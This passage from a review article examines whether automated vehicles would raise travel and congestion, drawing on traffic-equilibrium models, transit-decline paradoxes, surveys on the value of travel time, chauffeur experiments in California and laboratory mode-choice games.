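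Now suppose that automation doubles the capacity of the motorway but not of the city streets, where traffic lights and pedestrians limit the flow. The motorway now takes a minute for every 100 cars, and about 1,670 drivers use it. They add traffic to both city streets, and every trip takes a little over 73 minutes. If automation doubled the capacity of the streets as well, every trip would take 62 minutes. Uneven gains seem more likely, since driving close together helps most where nothing interrupts the traffic. The proof that delay can rise doesn't show how often real networks have a layout that makes it rise.

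A company that runs a large fleet might avoid some of this. *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting* models ride-hailing companies whose AVs take the fastest route to pick up customers. Once a customer is aboard, the company can make the AV take a slower route. A company could spread traffic out this way, which individual drivers have no reason to do. But companies seek profit, and research that the paper reviews suggests that they may send too many AVs to busy, congested districts.

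### When riders leave transit

The bottleneck models leave out trains and buses. Anthony Downs in 1962 and J. M. Thomson in 1977 described what can happen when they are included, a result known as the Downs-Thomson paradox. Transit, unlike a road, usually gets better as more people use it, because an operator with more passengers runs more trains and people wait less. If driving becomes easier, some passengers switch to cars. The operator then cuts service, which drives away more passengers, and the roads fill up. Everyone's trip, including the drivers', can end up worse than before driving became easier.

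Suppose 10,000 people commute into the city, 6,000 on the road from the start of this section and 4,000 by train. The train trip, including the wait, takes 44 minutes less one minute for every 1,000 riders, so both trips take 40 minutes and nobody has a reason to switch. Now automation makes driving feel 8 minutes shorter, though the cars go no faster. People switch from the train to the road until the two are equally good again, which happens when 8,000 drive. Their trip takes 50 minutes but feels like 42. The trip also takes 42 minutes for the 2,000 remaining train riders, because fewer trains run.

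The table shows the results under other assumptions, with costs in minutes as the commuters feel them. In the last three rows, driving feels 8 minutes shorter and automation also reduces the delay each car causes.

| What changes | Drivers | Transit riders | Cost of every trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before automation) | 6,000 | 4,000 | 40 |
| Driving feels 8 minutes shorter | 8,000 | 2,000 | 42 |
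| The same, but transit always takes 40 minutes | 7,600 | 2,400 | 40 |
| Each car also causes 16% less delay | 10,000 | 0 | 44 |
| Each car also causes 24% less delay | 10,000 | 0 | 40 |
| Each car also causes 50% less delay | 10,000 | 0 | 27 |

If the city pays to keep the train at 40 minutes however few people ride it, nobody gains or loses. People keep switching to cars until driving is no better than the train, so the added traffic cancels the whole benefit of automation, much as the longer queue does in the bottleneck model.

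Smoother traffic makes matters worse at first. A 16% cut in the delay per car draws the last riders off the train, and everyone ends up with a 44-minute trip, the worst result in the table. Once the train is empty, further cuts attract no new drivers, so they benefit those already on the road. A cut of more than 24% leaves everyone better off than before automation. At 50%, which is the doubling of capacity that van den Berg and Verhoef assume, everyone has a 27-minute trip and the city does not need the train. The example can therefore support either the pessimists or the optimists, depending again on how AVs affect capacity.

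Coordination would do better than any of the smaller improvements in the table. Before automation, the lowest average cost would be 32.8 minutes, with 1,750 people driving and everyone else on a frequent train. With cars that feel 8 minutes shorter, it would be 31.0 minutes, with 2,750 driving. Automation would thus save the average commuter 1.8 minutes in a city that could coordinate its commuters, while in one that could not it costs them 2 minutes. (This leaves out the cost of running the trains, and any charge that kept people off the road would have to come back to the commuters in some form.)

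The paradox needs fairly strong assumptions. As van den Berg and Verhoef point out, the standard version takes the total number of travellers as fixed, treats car and transit as perfect substitutes and ignores crowding on trains, and the paradox often disappears when economists relax these assumptions. In the example, everyone is indifferent between a 40-minute drive and a 40-minute train ride. If none of the 4,000 train riders would ever drive, because they like to read or dislike cars, the 6,000 drivers would each gain the full 8 minutes and nobody would lose. When some riders do leave a packed train, those who stay may benefit from the extra space. The paradox may therefore be fairly unlikely in a large city with crowded trains and loyal riders, and more likely in a smaller one with half-empty buses. Economists have also tested for the paradox in laboratory experiments with volunteers.

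### Pooling

Many planners hope to limit congestion by putting several passengers in each AV. Naumov, Keith and Fine (2020) found in *Unintended Consequences of Automated Vehicles and Pooling for Urban Transportation Systems* that pooling could make congestion worse. Naumov (2019) explains in *Essays on automated vehicles and the future of mobility* that their model follows a city over time. Commuters choose between driving and transit, and their choices change how attractive each option is, which affects later choices.

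Pooling at first takes vehicles off the road. Faster roads then attract new traffic, some of it from transit. Relihan describes the next step in *The unintended consequences of automated vehicles*, an article from the MIT business school where the three researchers worked. Transit loses fare revenue, its service deteriorates and more riders leave. Naumov and colleagues call this a "public transit death spiral". It can end with worse transit and more congestion than if nobody had promoted pooling.

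In the example of 10,000 commuters, pooling has the same effect as a cut in the delay per car, because each traveller needs a smaller share of a vehicle. If AVs carry an average of 1.2 people, each traveller causes about 16% less delay and everyone has the 44-minute trip. AVs would have to carry more than 1.3 people on average for everyone to be better off than before automation. This calculation overstates the benefit of pooling because it ignores detours to pick up other passengers.

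AVs may make even that average hard to reach. In another part of the thesis, Naumov used conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose between services that differ in price and other features. Respondents disliked sharing a ride and liked cheap trips. If automation makes all trips cheaper, people have less to gain from sharing, so Naumov expects them to choose pooling less often. This result comes from stated choices, but it is consistent with how people usually respond to discounts.

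Naumov, Keith and Fine argue that AVs and pooling can both help if policy makes driving less attractive at the same time. Relihan lists road pricing, taxes on vehicle miles and more lanes reserved for pooled vehicles among the measures the researchers considered, and mentions that AVs could take people to and from stations. In the example, a charge worth 21 minutes to each driver would produce the 31.0-minute average.

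The model shows that a spiral is possible but does not predict that one will happen. The spiral depends on how readily riders switch and on whether the operator responds to falling revenue by cutting service. A government can prevent the service cuts by covering the shortfall, as in the row of the table where the train always takes 40 minutes. How readily riders switch is easier to check, because ride-hailing has already given them a similar alternative.

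### Robotaxis as a form of transit

As with trains, the average cost of a robotaxi ride can fall as ridership rises, because a fleet's vehicles, software and depots cost roughly the same whether few or many people use them. If these fixed costs are $20,000 a day and each ride costs another $4, the average cost is $12 with 2,500 riders and $6 with 10,000. *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* adds this falling average cost to the bottleneck model, with commuters choosing between a robotaxi and their own car.

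The paradox then appears even without trains. Suppose a regulator sets the fare at average cost, so that the operator breaks even, and the city widens the road. Driving improves, so some passengers go back to their own cars. The operator's fixed costs are spread over fewer riders, the fare rises, and commuters can end up worse off than they were on the narrower road.

Falling average costs also mean that the system can settle at either high or low ridership, so the timing of regulation matters. If the regulator requires a break-even fare while ridership is low, the fare is high and keeps people away. If an unregulated monopoly has already built up its ridership, the same rule lowers the fare and attracts more people. A fare that covered only the $4 cost of each additional ride would be lower still, but the operator would need a subsidy.

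Whether cheap rides are best for society depends on the same two effects as in van den Berg and Verhoef's model. If AVs mainly increase capacity, encouraging people to use them benefits society. If AVs mainly make time in traffic less unpleasant, and the city has no congestion toll, the break-even fare or even a monopolist's fare can lead to a lower total cost than the $4 fare. Similarly, in the American example, the monopolist limited AVs to the best share of commuters when capacity didn't change.

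Li and Zardini (2026), in *To Own or Not to Own?*, model a market in which people who own AVs can rent them out as robotaxis between their own trips. The rental income makes owning a car more affordable, but the extra robotaxis also make it easier to live without one. With American data on travel and vehicle costs, car ownership in the model rises or falls depending on population density, the cost of an AV and how the platform operates. More ownership would probably increase traffic, because an additional mile costs less in one's own car than in a robotaxi.

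## Surveys of how people expect to travel

The models in the last section assume a saving, such as a 20% lower value of travel time or a drive that feels 8 minutes shorter. Most of the evidence for such figures comes from surveys, because until recently researchers had hardly any passengers in driverless cars to observe. *Understanding User Behaviour in Autonomous Mobility* (2026), a review of 81 studies, found that researchers still rely mainly on stated-preference surveys, in which people choose between hypothetical trips.

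### From choices to a value of time

Correia, de Looff and colleagues (2019), in *On the impact of vehicle automation on the value of travel time*, asked about 500 people in the Netherlands to choose between three ways of commuting: an ordinary car, an AV with an office interior and an AV with a leisure interior. In surveys like this, the times and costs vary from one question to the next, so each answer gives a little information about how much money a person would give up to save time. Researchers then fit a model that gives every option a score:

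score = constant − a × minutes − b × euros

The constant covers whatever else people like or dislike about the vehicle, and people are most likely to choose the option with the highest score. The value of travel time is a divided by b, which is how many euros less a trip would have to cost to make up for one more minute of travel. For example, in *Use of travel time in a shared automated vehicle*, Öztürker, Nordhoff and colleagues (2026) surveyed 104 people in Delft and estimated a at 0.0952 and b at 0.439 for an ordinary car. That comes to 21.7 cents a minute, or €13.0 an hour.

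### How far the value falls

Correia and colleagues also worked out what economic theory predicts. Commuters normally can't earn while they travel. If they can do paid work on the way, they no longer lose the wage, so their value of travel time depends only on how much they enjoy working compared with travelling. If they enjoy both equally, they don't mind how long the trip takes. For leisure on the way, which earns nothing, the theory predicts no change in the value of travel time, provided that riding is no more pleasant than driving. The survey results roughly matched these predictions. People valued an hour of travel at €7.47 in an ordinary car, €5.50 in the office AV and €8.17 in the leisure AV.

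Kolarova, Steck and Bahamonde-Birke (2019), in *Assessing the effect of autonomous driving on value of travel time savings*, found that autonomous driving reduced this value by 41% for commuting but did not change it significantly for leisure or shopping trips. Several surveys suggest that robotaxis reduce the value less than private AVs do. In Germany, Steck, Kolarova and colleagues found in *How Autonomous Driving May Affect the Value of Travel Time Savings* (2018) that commuters minded time in a robotaxi 10% less than time at the wheel. The reduction for a private AV was 31%, according to Singleton (2019), in *Discussing the "positive utilities" of autonomous vehicles*. Singleton also cites a survey of 435 Australians by Krueger, Rashidi and Rose, who compared people's existing way of travelling to robotaxis, with and without strangers on board.

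| Survey | Trip | Vehicle | Change in value of travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correia and colleagues | Commute | Private AV, office interior | 26% lower |
| Correia and colleagues | Commute | Private AV, leisure interior | 9% higher |
| Kolarova and colleagues | Commute | AV | 41% lower |
| Kolarova and colleagues | Leisure, shopping | AV | No significant change |
| Steck and colleagues | Commute | Private AV | 31% lower |
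| Steck and colleagues | Commute | Robotaxi | 10% lower |
| Krueger and colleagues | Existing trip | Robotaxi, riding alone | About 35% lower |
| Krueger and colleagues | Existing trip | Robotaxi, sharing with strangers | About 10% lower |
| Öztürker and colleagues | Trips in Delft | Robotaxi, before a test ride | 31% higher |
| Öztürker and colleagues | Trips in Delft | Robotaxi, working, after a test ride | 11% higher |

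The Delft results seem to contradict the others because of how participants felt about money. They minded a minute in the robotaxi about as much as a minute in a car (0.0911 against 0.0952), but they minded a euro of robotaxi fare much less than a euro spent on driving (0.321 against 0.439), perhaps because they expected a robotaxi to save them the costs of owning and parking a car. The value of time is the time figure divided by the money figure, so it is higher for the robotaxi. If we use the car's money figure for both, the value is 4% lower in the robotaxi than in the car before the test ride, and 19% lower for people working in it afterwards. This is arguably the better guide to how tiresome people find the time, since a euro buys the same things whichever vehicle it was saved on.

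The 35% cut in the 20-mile commute example is therefore plausible for commuting in a private AV, but too high for many other trips. Estimates vary so widely that *Measuring the relative impact of factors influencing autonomous vehicle value* (Huda, Currie and Kamruzzaman, 2024) concluded from 24 studies that consensus "remains elusive".

### Whether people will use the time

Singleton argues that forecasters expect too much of the time AVs free up. Riding in an AV will probably feel more like being a passenger in a car than on a train. About two-thirds of people get motion sickness in cars, and AVs could make this worse because passengers cannot anticipate the vehicle's movements as well as a driver can. A gentler ride would help, but Singleton cites a simulation in which AVs that accelerated no faster than trains lost some of their advantage at intersections. There may therefore be a partial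 trade-off between comfort and extra road capacity, which the bottleneck models treat as separate benefits.

Many trips are also too short to settle down to a task. Even on trains, where people could work, 19% of British passengers in one survey spent most of the journey looking out of the window or watching other people. When researchers asked 1,000 Germans what they would do in an AV, only about 13% expected to work. *Self-driving vehicles will have limited impact on productivity* (Degroat, 2016) reported an early American estimate that about 62% of people would be unlikely to become more productive.

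TOMNET (2024), a transport research centre, reported on a survey in the southern United States from 2019 and 2020. For trips taken alone, about 38% of people fell into a group that would use the time actively and 20% into one that would use it passively. Another 24% would stay alert, and 19% would not ride at all.

These arguments are mainly about work, but driving is tiring, so people could benefit from being driven even if they did nothing useful on the way. Singleton expects relief from stress to account for more of any fall in the value of time than productivity does. Commuters in Portland, Oregon, chose how to travel based more on how satisfying the trip was than on what they could do on the way. Passengers were less frustrated and stressed than drivers, although they also felt less in control. A given fall in the value of time encourages the same amount of extra travel whatever its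 cause, but the cause affects which trips change. People can feel relief from driving on a ten-minute trip to the shops, but they mostly can't use that time to work on a laptop.

If relief mattered a great deal, however, Kolarova and colleagues should have found a lower value of time on shopping and leisure trips, and Correia and colleagues should have found one in the leisure AV. People may not yet trust the vehicles enough to imagine relaxing in them. When Correia and colleagues described the same trips to a separate group as rides with a chauffeur, the values were systematically lower, and they attribute the gap to distrust of AVs. People also may not mind driving to places they want to go. *Reduced value of time for autonomous vehicle users* gives reasons why the value might stay the same or even rise.

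### Extra trips, longer trips and empty ones

The value people place on travel time does not directly show how many more trips they would make, so some researchers ask them. *The Induced Demand Implications of Alternative Adoption Modalities of Automated Vehicles*, by Batur, Mondal, Chandra Bhat of the University of Texas and colleagues, analyses answers from 3,032 people in Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and Tampa in 2019. All of them had at least some familiarity with AVs. About 27% thought they would probably make more trips if they had access to one, 55% thought it unlikely and the rest were neutral.

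Among people who planned both to own an AV and to use robotaxis, 44% were likely to make extra trips, compared with 5.5% of those who wanted neither. Batur and colleagues conclude that ownership would add more travel than robotaxis and recommend policies to curb it. The raw answers give little support for that conclusion, since the share was 21% for people who planned only to own an AV and also for those who planned only to use robotaxis. A difference appears once their model adjusts for income, attitudes and other characteristics. For every 100 people who now reject AVs, the model predicts that 14 more would be likely to make extra trips if all 100 used only robotaxis, 21 more if they only bought AVs, and 38 more if they did both. The model assumes that the way people adopt AVs affects how much they travel, but someone who already wants to travel more might buy an AV for that reason.

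In the survey, people with conditions that limit their driving and people in households without a car were more likely to expect extra trips, while those with household incomes of $100,000 or more were less likely. Many of the new trips would therefore be made by people who cannot now travel as much as they want, and for whom the private gain d is probably large. People committed to protecting the environment were no less likely than others to expect extra trips, which weakens the case for any solution to the dilemma that depends on travellers voluntarily holding back. The answers cannot be converted into miles, because "somewhat likely" could mean one more trip a month or one a day.

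There is less evidence on longer commutes and house moves. At a conference in 2017, 45% of 109 specialists in travel surveys were certain that commuters would accept longer trips in AVs, 39% answered "perhaps" and 16% thought they never would. With the 26% cut in the value of time that Correia and colleagues found, a commuter could travel about 24 miles for the same generalised cost as the 20-mile drive in the earlier example. With the 41% cut, the distance would be about 28 miles. A household could live that much further out without a costlier commute, but schools, jobs and house prices also affect whether it would move.

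Empty trips are difficult to ask about. Batur and colleagues told people that AVs could run errands, collect children and park themselves, then asked about additional trips that "you" would make. Someone who sends the car to pick up the shopping may not think of that as making a trip. Trips with children on board may also be slow to appear, since a 2026 American survey covered by InsideEVs found that parents were much less accepting of the technology.

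### Leaving transit and sharing rides

In Germany, Pakusch, Stevens and colleagues (2018) studied how AVs would change people's choice of transport. For *Unintended Effects of Autonomous Driving*, they asked 302 people online to compare present and future ways of travelling, two at a time. The companion paper, *Shared Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that full automation would help car-sharing more than private cars, but that car-sharing would grow mainly at the expense of public transport. A driverless shared car is close to a robotaxi, so this kind of switching can start a decline in transit. However, the study ranks preferences and doesn't show how many riders would leave, which depends on fares and waiting times.

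Öztürker and colleagues found a similar preference on a smaller scale. Before the test rides, people who saw travel as a chance to work leaned towards the bus or tram. Afterwards they leaned towards the robotaxi, which offered the same chance with more privacy. But the shift may be modest. Singleton cites a model of commuters in Northern California that assumed AVs were as convenient for doing other things as commuter trains. The share of commuters travelling by car rose by only about two percentage points. The model covers only what people can do on the way, not relief from driving or cheaper fares.

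Sharing a robotaxi with strangers removes much of its appeal. In the Australian survey, people minded time in a robotaxi about a third less than time on their usual trip if they rode alone, but only a tenth less if they shared. This makes it harder to persuade people to pool, as Naumov also found. But people who did pool would have less reason than solo riders to travel further, so a city that could persuade them would have both fewer vehicles and less extra travel.

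### Answers from people who have ridden

In a few cities, researchers can now survey people about driverless cars they have used. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) surveyed people in March 2025 in Wuhan, where driverless taxis have operated widely since early 2024. About 60% of respondents had ridden in one. Over 70% of all respondents agreed that the rides were comfortable, and about 66% thought the taxis were safe.

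Americans have much less experience. In February 2026, 5% had ridden in a driverless car and 71% would not be comfortable doing so, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). A survey by the TBD National Center at the University of Texas found that 7% had ridden in one, and a 2026 Gallup poll reported by the Miami Herald found about 10%. Pew found that riders were more comfortable than other people, but riding may not be the cause, since comfortable people are more likely to try it. In the University of Texas survey, riding was also more common among men (10.2%) than women (4.1%), and among people with higher incomes.

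The Gallup poll also found that 19% of Americans would want to own or lease a driverless car if one became available in the next 20 years, the same as in 2018. In the survey that Batur and colleagues used, about 65% expected to buy one eventually. The two surveys asked different questions, and Batur and colleagues' sample was better educated than the population and left out people who had never heard of AVs. Still, forecasts of private AV travel based on these two figures would differ greatly.

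### Congestion in hypothetical trips

Survey respondents do not have to pay for the options they choose, so they may pick an AV that they would not pay for in real life. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Driving* that answers about a vehicle few people know may be speculative. Surveys could underestimate demand if distrust of the technology fades, or overestimate it if a spotless mobile office becomes less appealing with daily use. In the Delft study, a ride changed some of the answers, even though a hidden human was driving.

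More experience with AVs would not make people's survey answers account for congestion. Stated-preference surveys specify how long each trip takes, but on real roads that depends on what everyone else chooses. The surveys can therefore measure d, the traveller's own gain, but not e, the harm to others. The answers apply to the first person to buy an AV. In van den Berg and Verhoef's American example, that person gains more than four times as much per trip as each commuter does once everyone has an AV.

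## Experiments with chauffeurs and in the laboratory

A chauffeur can do most of what an AV would do for its owner, including driving the car home without passengers. Researchers at the University of California provided households with personal drivers and tracked the people and their cars. This let them observe how people travel when they don't have to drive, instead of asking them to imagine it.

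### The Bay Area pilot

*Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (Harb, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that gave 13 households in the San Francisco Bay Area 60 hours of free chauffeur service to use in one week in the summer of 2017. The chauffeur drove the household's own car, so participants still paid for fuel and parking. They could also send the car out without them, for example to pick up a meal or a friend. A phone app and a device in the car recorded their travel during that week and the weeks before and after.

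Four of the main participants were millennials, four had families and five were retired. All owned and drove a car. Together they averaged 3,344 miles a week in the two ordinary weeks and covered 6,118 in the week with the chauffeur, 83% more. Harb had expected an increase of 20% to 30%, according to Jalopnik's *Zombie Miles And Napa Weekends*.

Trips after 6 p.m. rose by 88% and trips of more than 20 miles by 91%, and retirees increased both the most. One retiree warned the researchers that she would make a poor subject because she mostly took short trips in her neighbourhood, but she then more than tripled her car travel. She put this down partly to the novelty of having a chauffeur, but she also took longer trips she had wanted to make for some time.

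The chauffeur drove alone for 21% of the additional miles and drove friends or relatives without the main participant for another 13%.

Thirteen people are too few for a forecast. One retiree, whose travel rose from 117 miles to 516, accounts for 14% of the increase. The researchers also could not measure a shift away from transit, because their participants hardly used transit.

### The Sacramento study

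*Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger version, run around Sacramento between August 2019 and March 2020. The researchers invited 862 households that had answered a regional travel survey in 2018 and recruited 50, but the pandemic stopped the last seven from taking part, leaving 43. They sought a mix of ages, incomes, locations and weekly mileages, and deliberately included more people who used transit, cycled or walked.

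Households had a chauffeur for 60 hours a week, 34 of them for one week and nine for two. The researchers again compared the chauffeur period with a week before and a week after. This time they tracked every household car and nearly every adult, and the chauffeurs recorded who was on board.

With a chauffeur, the households' VMT rose by 60% overall, with increases for individual households ranging from 3% to 700%. The number of trips by all means of travel rose by 25%, and 85% of the additional trips were empty. (The report's abstract can be read as saying that 85% of all trips were empty, but *Glimpse of the Future*, the 2022 journal version by Harb, Malik and colleagues, makes clear that the figure refers to the additional trips.) The household members and their passengers made only about 4% more trips, a difference that could be due to chance, but their trips were 17% longer on average.

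Empty trips account for 47.5% of the additional miles. The report's summary gives the share as over half, which is true only if it includes the 6.1% from trips that carried just children, friends or relatives from outside the household. Without the empty trips, vehicle miles traveled would still have risen by 33%.

In two thirds of the empty trips, which made up 78% of the empty miles, the car was driving home after dropping someone off or going to pick someone up. Errands made up 13% of the empty miles and shopping 4%. Some people who normally commuted by transit, bicycle or foot went by car instead and sent it home, because parking in downtown Sacramento is scarce and expensive. Other households used the chauffeur to share one car between several people and drove their other cars 53% less, so some of the empty miles let them manage with fewer cars.

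### Who travelled more

The groups in the table overlap, and some contain only about ten households, so the differences between them are rough.

| Households | Change in VMT | Change without empty trips |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | +121% | +101% |
| People living alone | +113% | +58% |
| Families with children | +18% | −10% |
| Under 127 miles a week in 2018 | +137% | +110% |
| 127 to 243 miles a week | +93% | +52% |
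| Over 243 miles a week | +27% | +5% |
| Used transit, cycled or walked fairly often | +102% | +68% |
| Depended on the car | +27% | +7% |

The increase was also larger for low-income households (63%) than for high-income ones (36%), and in the suburbs (75%) than in urban areas (34%). Families with children changed least, perhaps because their schedules were the least flexible. Only one of the 11 households with children ever sent a child out alone with the chauffeur.

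Households that drove least had the largest percentage increases, but they may add about as much traffic as those that drove most, because they started from very few miles. Households in the highest-mileage group averaged about 74 miles a day in ordinary weeks, or 518 a week, so a 27% increase adds 140 miles. A household that normally drove 100 miles a week would add 137 miles if its travel rose by 137%. However, the high-mileage household's extra miles are mostly driven with nobody in the car, while the other household's are mostly trips that somebody wanted to make.

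People also made 71% fewer trips by transit, 58% fewer by ride-hailing, 37% fewer by bicycle and 13% fewer on foot. (The abstract gives 70%, 55%, 38% and 10%.) The fall in walking could be due to chance, and 28% of the households walked further than usual. Only nine households used transit, for commuting and for long trips such as the one to San Francisco. They cut nearly all their transit miles, but transit accounted for about 2% of all trips in the ordinary weeks, so this is weak evidence about how many riders a city would lose.

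*Estimating short-term travel demand models that incorporate personally owned autonomous vehicles*, a paper by the same team, fitted statistical models to the Sacramento data. The models showed no significant change in people's daily activity patterns, when they travelled or how they chose destinations. The main change was in how people chose their mode of travel. This fits the small rise in the number of trips, although with so few households the models could easily have missed a modest change in destinations.

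The household with the 700% increase consisted of an elderly person and a person whose disability prevented them from driving. The disabled person normally travelled about 200 miles a week by transit. With the chauffeur, they travelled about 350 miles a week by car, their one-hour commute took half as long, and they went more than twice as far for social activities. This is the shift from transit to cars that planners worry about, but it was probably also one of the largest benefits anyone in the study received.

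### Whether the increase is too high or too low

The driver was free, but the households paid for fuel, parking and tolls, so an extra mile cost them about what it would cost the owner of a private AV. Harb and colleagues assume that AVs will cost about as much as ordinary cars, which they consider reasonable given published estimates. If AVs cost more to buy, fewer households would own one, but those that did would still pay only the running costs for another trip. The result does not apply to robotaxis, because their passengers pay a fare for every trip.

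Novelty probably contributed to the 60% increase in VMT. Participants had a chauffeur for a week or two and knew that the service would end, and one admitted to looking for ways to use it. Some of the empty trips were extravagant, including a 120-mile round trip to deliver a package and a 45-mile one to fetch food. Harb and colleagues tested the effect of unusual trips by leaving them out. The increase falls to 44% without trips that started or ended outside the Sacramento region, and to 47% without trips longer than 25 miles.

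They also compared households that had the service for one week with those that had it for two. Weekly VMT rose by 80% in the two-week households and by 56% in the others. If novelty were the main cause, the two-week households should have had the smaller increase, because they could spread their special outings over a longer period. But most of them normally drove very little, and such households had large increases anyway. A fairer test is to compare the two weeks within the same households. Six of the nine drove less in the second week, by 6% to 55%, while two drove more and one hardly changed. Harb and colleagues attribute most of the difference to single events, such as a trip to San Francisco. Data from nine households over two weeks cannot show whether people would keep taking such trips once they owned an AV.

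Participants could also save up trips for the chauffeur, a concern that Don MacKenzie, a transport researcher at the University of Washington, raised about the pilot in Jalopnik's article. If a household that normally drives 200 miles a week moves a 40-mile outing from the week before into the chauffeur week, it drives 160, 240 and 200 miles over the three weeks. Its mileage in the chauffeur week is then 33% above the average of the other two, although its total mileage has not changed.

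In Sacramento, 34% of participants agreed that they had rescheduled some activities in this way. Harb and colleagues reply that total travel did not differ significantly between the weeks before and after the service, or between those weeks and a week the same households recorded in 2018. Comparing the weeks before and after does not help much, because people could have moved trips out of both. The 2018 comparison is better evidence, but with 43 households it could only detect a large shift.

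Volunteers may respond more strongly than other people would. Only about one in 17 invited households joined the study. Of the participants, 88% had a degree, compared with 29% in the region, and two thirds said they couldn't wait for AVs. Harb and colleagues accept that the results may therefore exaggerate the increase for the general population, but argue that they are relevant to the early years because educated, well-off enthusiasts would probably be the first to buy AVs. They did not weight the results to match the region, because a few households would then have had to represent many very different ones.

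Other features of the study probably lowered the figure. Having a human in the car made some people use it less. About half the participants agreed that the chauffeur made them or their passengers uncomfortable, and one cancelled a late-night trip because the chauffeur had to start early the next morning. The 60-hour limit ruled out many spontaneous trips. The study also left out households without a car, some of which would have had the most to gain. Two weeks is too short for anyone to move house or take a more distant job.

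Seventy percent of participants agreed that they would have used a real AV more than the chauffeur, so Harb and colleagues suggest that the 60% increase may be an underestimate. But this answer is about a hypothetical vehicle, and the experiment was meant to improve on that kind of evidence. People may also find a chauffeur more reassuring than a computer, as the Dutch survey by Correia and colleagues suggested. Harb and colleagues think that distrust will affect whether people buy an AV more than how they use one they own.

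The experiment's largest omission for the dilemma is congestion. Forty-three households cannot noticeably slow a region's traffic, so each could travel more without being delayed by the others' extra trips. If everyone on a road already at capacity drove 60% more and the capacity stayed the same, a trip that takes 20 minutes on an empty road would go from 23 minutes to about 40, according to the U.S. Bureau of Public Roads formula. Many people would then cut back, travel at other times or return to the train. Like the surveys, the experiment is therefore a better guide to the first owners of automated vehicles than to a city full of them. Harb and colleagues designed it that way and explicitly left out future changes in congestion.

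Congestion might discourage empty trips less than trips with people on board, since nobody in an empty car loses time. When an empty car is stuck in traffic, its owner pays a little more for fuel and may have to wait for it to arrive. If so, the share of empty miles could be higher in a city full of AVs than it was in the Sacramento experiment.

### Road or transit in the laboratory

The chauffeur studies cover individual households, but the dilemma also depends on how people respond to each other. Economists study this with games in which volunteers repeatedly choose between two ways of travelling. Each person's payoff, normally in real money, depends on how many others make the same choice. Some researchers call the options "Route A" and "Route B" so that feelings about cars and buses do not affect the results.

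Denant-Boemont and Hammiche (2012), in *Downs-Thomson paradox and public transit capacity choice in the laboratory*, tested whether widening a road can leave everyone worse off by drawing passengers away from transit. An operator first chose how much transit capacity to provide, and travellers then chose between road and transit. In theory, the operator does best by providing as little as possible. When the researchers increased road capacity, travellers switched to the road and unintentionally lowered the whole group's payoff, as the paradox predicts. According to *Public Transit Capacity and Users' Choice*, an earlier version of the paper, the number of people on each mode came very close to the equilibrium.

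Two results did not fit the theory. Operators provided more transit than the theory predicts for people who care only about their own payoff, which would soften a decline in service. Payoffs also did not recover when the researchers reduced road capacity. If real cities behave the same way, removing road space after people have left transit might not undo the damage. But the abstract game leaves out habits, house moves and other things that make real commuters slow to change.

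When transit improves with more riders, there can be a good equilibrium with most people on transit and a bad one with most people in cars. In *Coordination Behavior in Mode Choice*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2021) studied when groups get stuck in the bad one. Groups were more likely to reach the good equilibrium if more people chose public transport at the start and if they had clear information about the options. They took longer to reach it when more people had to switch before switching became worthwhile. In this kind of game, it is easier for a city to keep its riders as AVs arrive than to win them back later.

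Other experiments have changed the payoffs directly. In *Commuters mode choice as a coordination problem*, 204 office workers in Hyderabad, India, played a game in which they chose between a bus and a car. Bus subsidies and higher parking costs moved them towards the bus and increased the group's total benefits. In a laboratory experiment by Gagnepain, Massoni and colleagues (2024), *The Effect of Public Transport Pricing Policy*, separate peak and off-peak fares attracted more people to transit than flat-rate subscriptions did, as did fares that combined a fixed charge with a charge per trip.

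These games show how people respond to payoffs that the experimenters chose. They support the dilemma's claim that selfish choices lead to a bad outcome, at least where the payoffs have the right structure. They cannot show whether real AVs would produce such payoffs, that is, whether e is larger than d.

### Laboratory games about automated vehicles

None of these laboratory games used automated cars. Two experiments described one option to participants as an AV, but in both the AV was the choice that helped other people. Nobody appears to have tested the reverse case, in which people are tempted to leave transit for an AV and everyone ends up worse off.

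One of the two is the driverless-taxi game by Zhang and colleagues. Volunteers played 60 to 80 rounds, and the researchers ended the game at a random point so that nobody could plan for the last round. After each round, some participants learned only the cost of their own choice, while others also saw the cost of the alternative. Fewer people chose the taxi when they could see both costs.

With nine taxis, a taxi passenger's cost is 39 and a driver's is 35. A passenger would not gain by switching to driving, because a driver's cost with eight taxis is 40. But passengers who can see that drivers are better off may object to the difference and switch anyway. The costs are equal only when five people take the taxi, and everyone's cost is then 55. Zhang and colleagues found that a model in which people dislike unequal outcomes explained the choices better than one in which they consider only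 their own costs. Rewarding people who chose the taxi in more than half of the paid rounds reduced congestion and raised total welfare, especially when participants could see both costs.

Zhang, Hess, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination behavior in travel mode choice*, found much the same in a newer game. With limited information, participants' choices were close to the equilibrium. With full information, fewer people chose AVs than in the equilibrium, and the group as a whole was worse off. The result lay between equality and the equilibrium because some participants cared about equal payoffs while others pursued their own.

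In Han and colleagues' game, information helped people coordinate on a choice that was good for all of them. In the AV games it did harm, because cooperative participants saw that others were doing better at their expense. The AV games are closer to the social-mobility dilemma, in which the person on the train can see that the person in the CAV has the higher payoff. Chremos and colleagues hoped that a preference for equal shares might keep people on the train, but in the AV games it led people away from the cooperative choice.

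## Evidence from partly automated cars and ride-hailing

Researchers can also study products and services that people already pay for. Many private cars now steer and keep their distance from the car ahead while the owner supervises, which removes part of the work of driving. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft remove all of it for a fare. People have used both for years rather than a week, though neither is a driverless car. In some cities, ride-hailing has grown enough to slow other traffic.

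### Cars that drive under supervision

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and matches its speed to the traffic, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over. Hardman (2020), in *Travel Behavior Changes Among Users of Partially Automated Vehicles*, interviewed 36 owners in Northern California and asked, before mentioning Autopilot, whether they travelled more than in their previous car. Seventeen thought they did or might, 16 saw no change and three could not say. Thirteen of the 17 gave Autopilot as a reason, because it left them less tired and stressed, but all 13 also gave other reasons, such as cheap electricity or a quieter car. Ten of the 13 said they would travel less without Autopilot.

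Nine owners had replaced some flights with long drives, including one who used to fly to Oregon every month to see family. Ten owners were more willing to drive in stop-and-go traffic.

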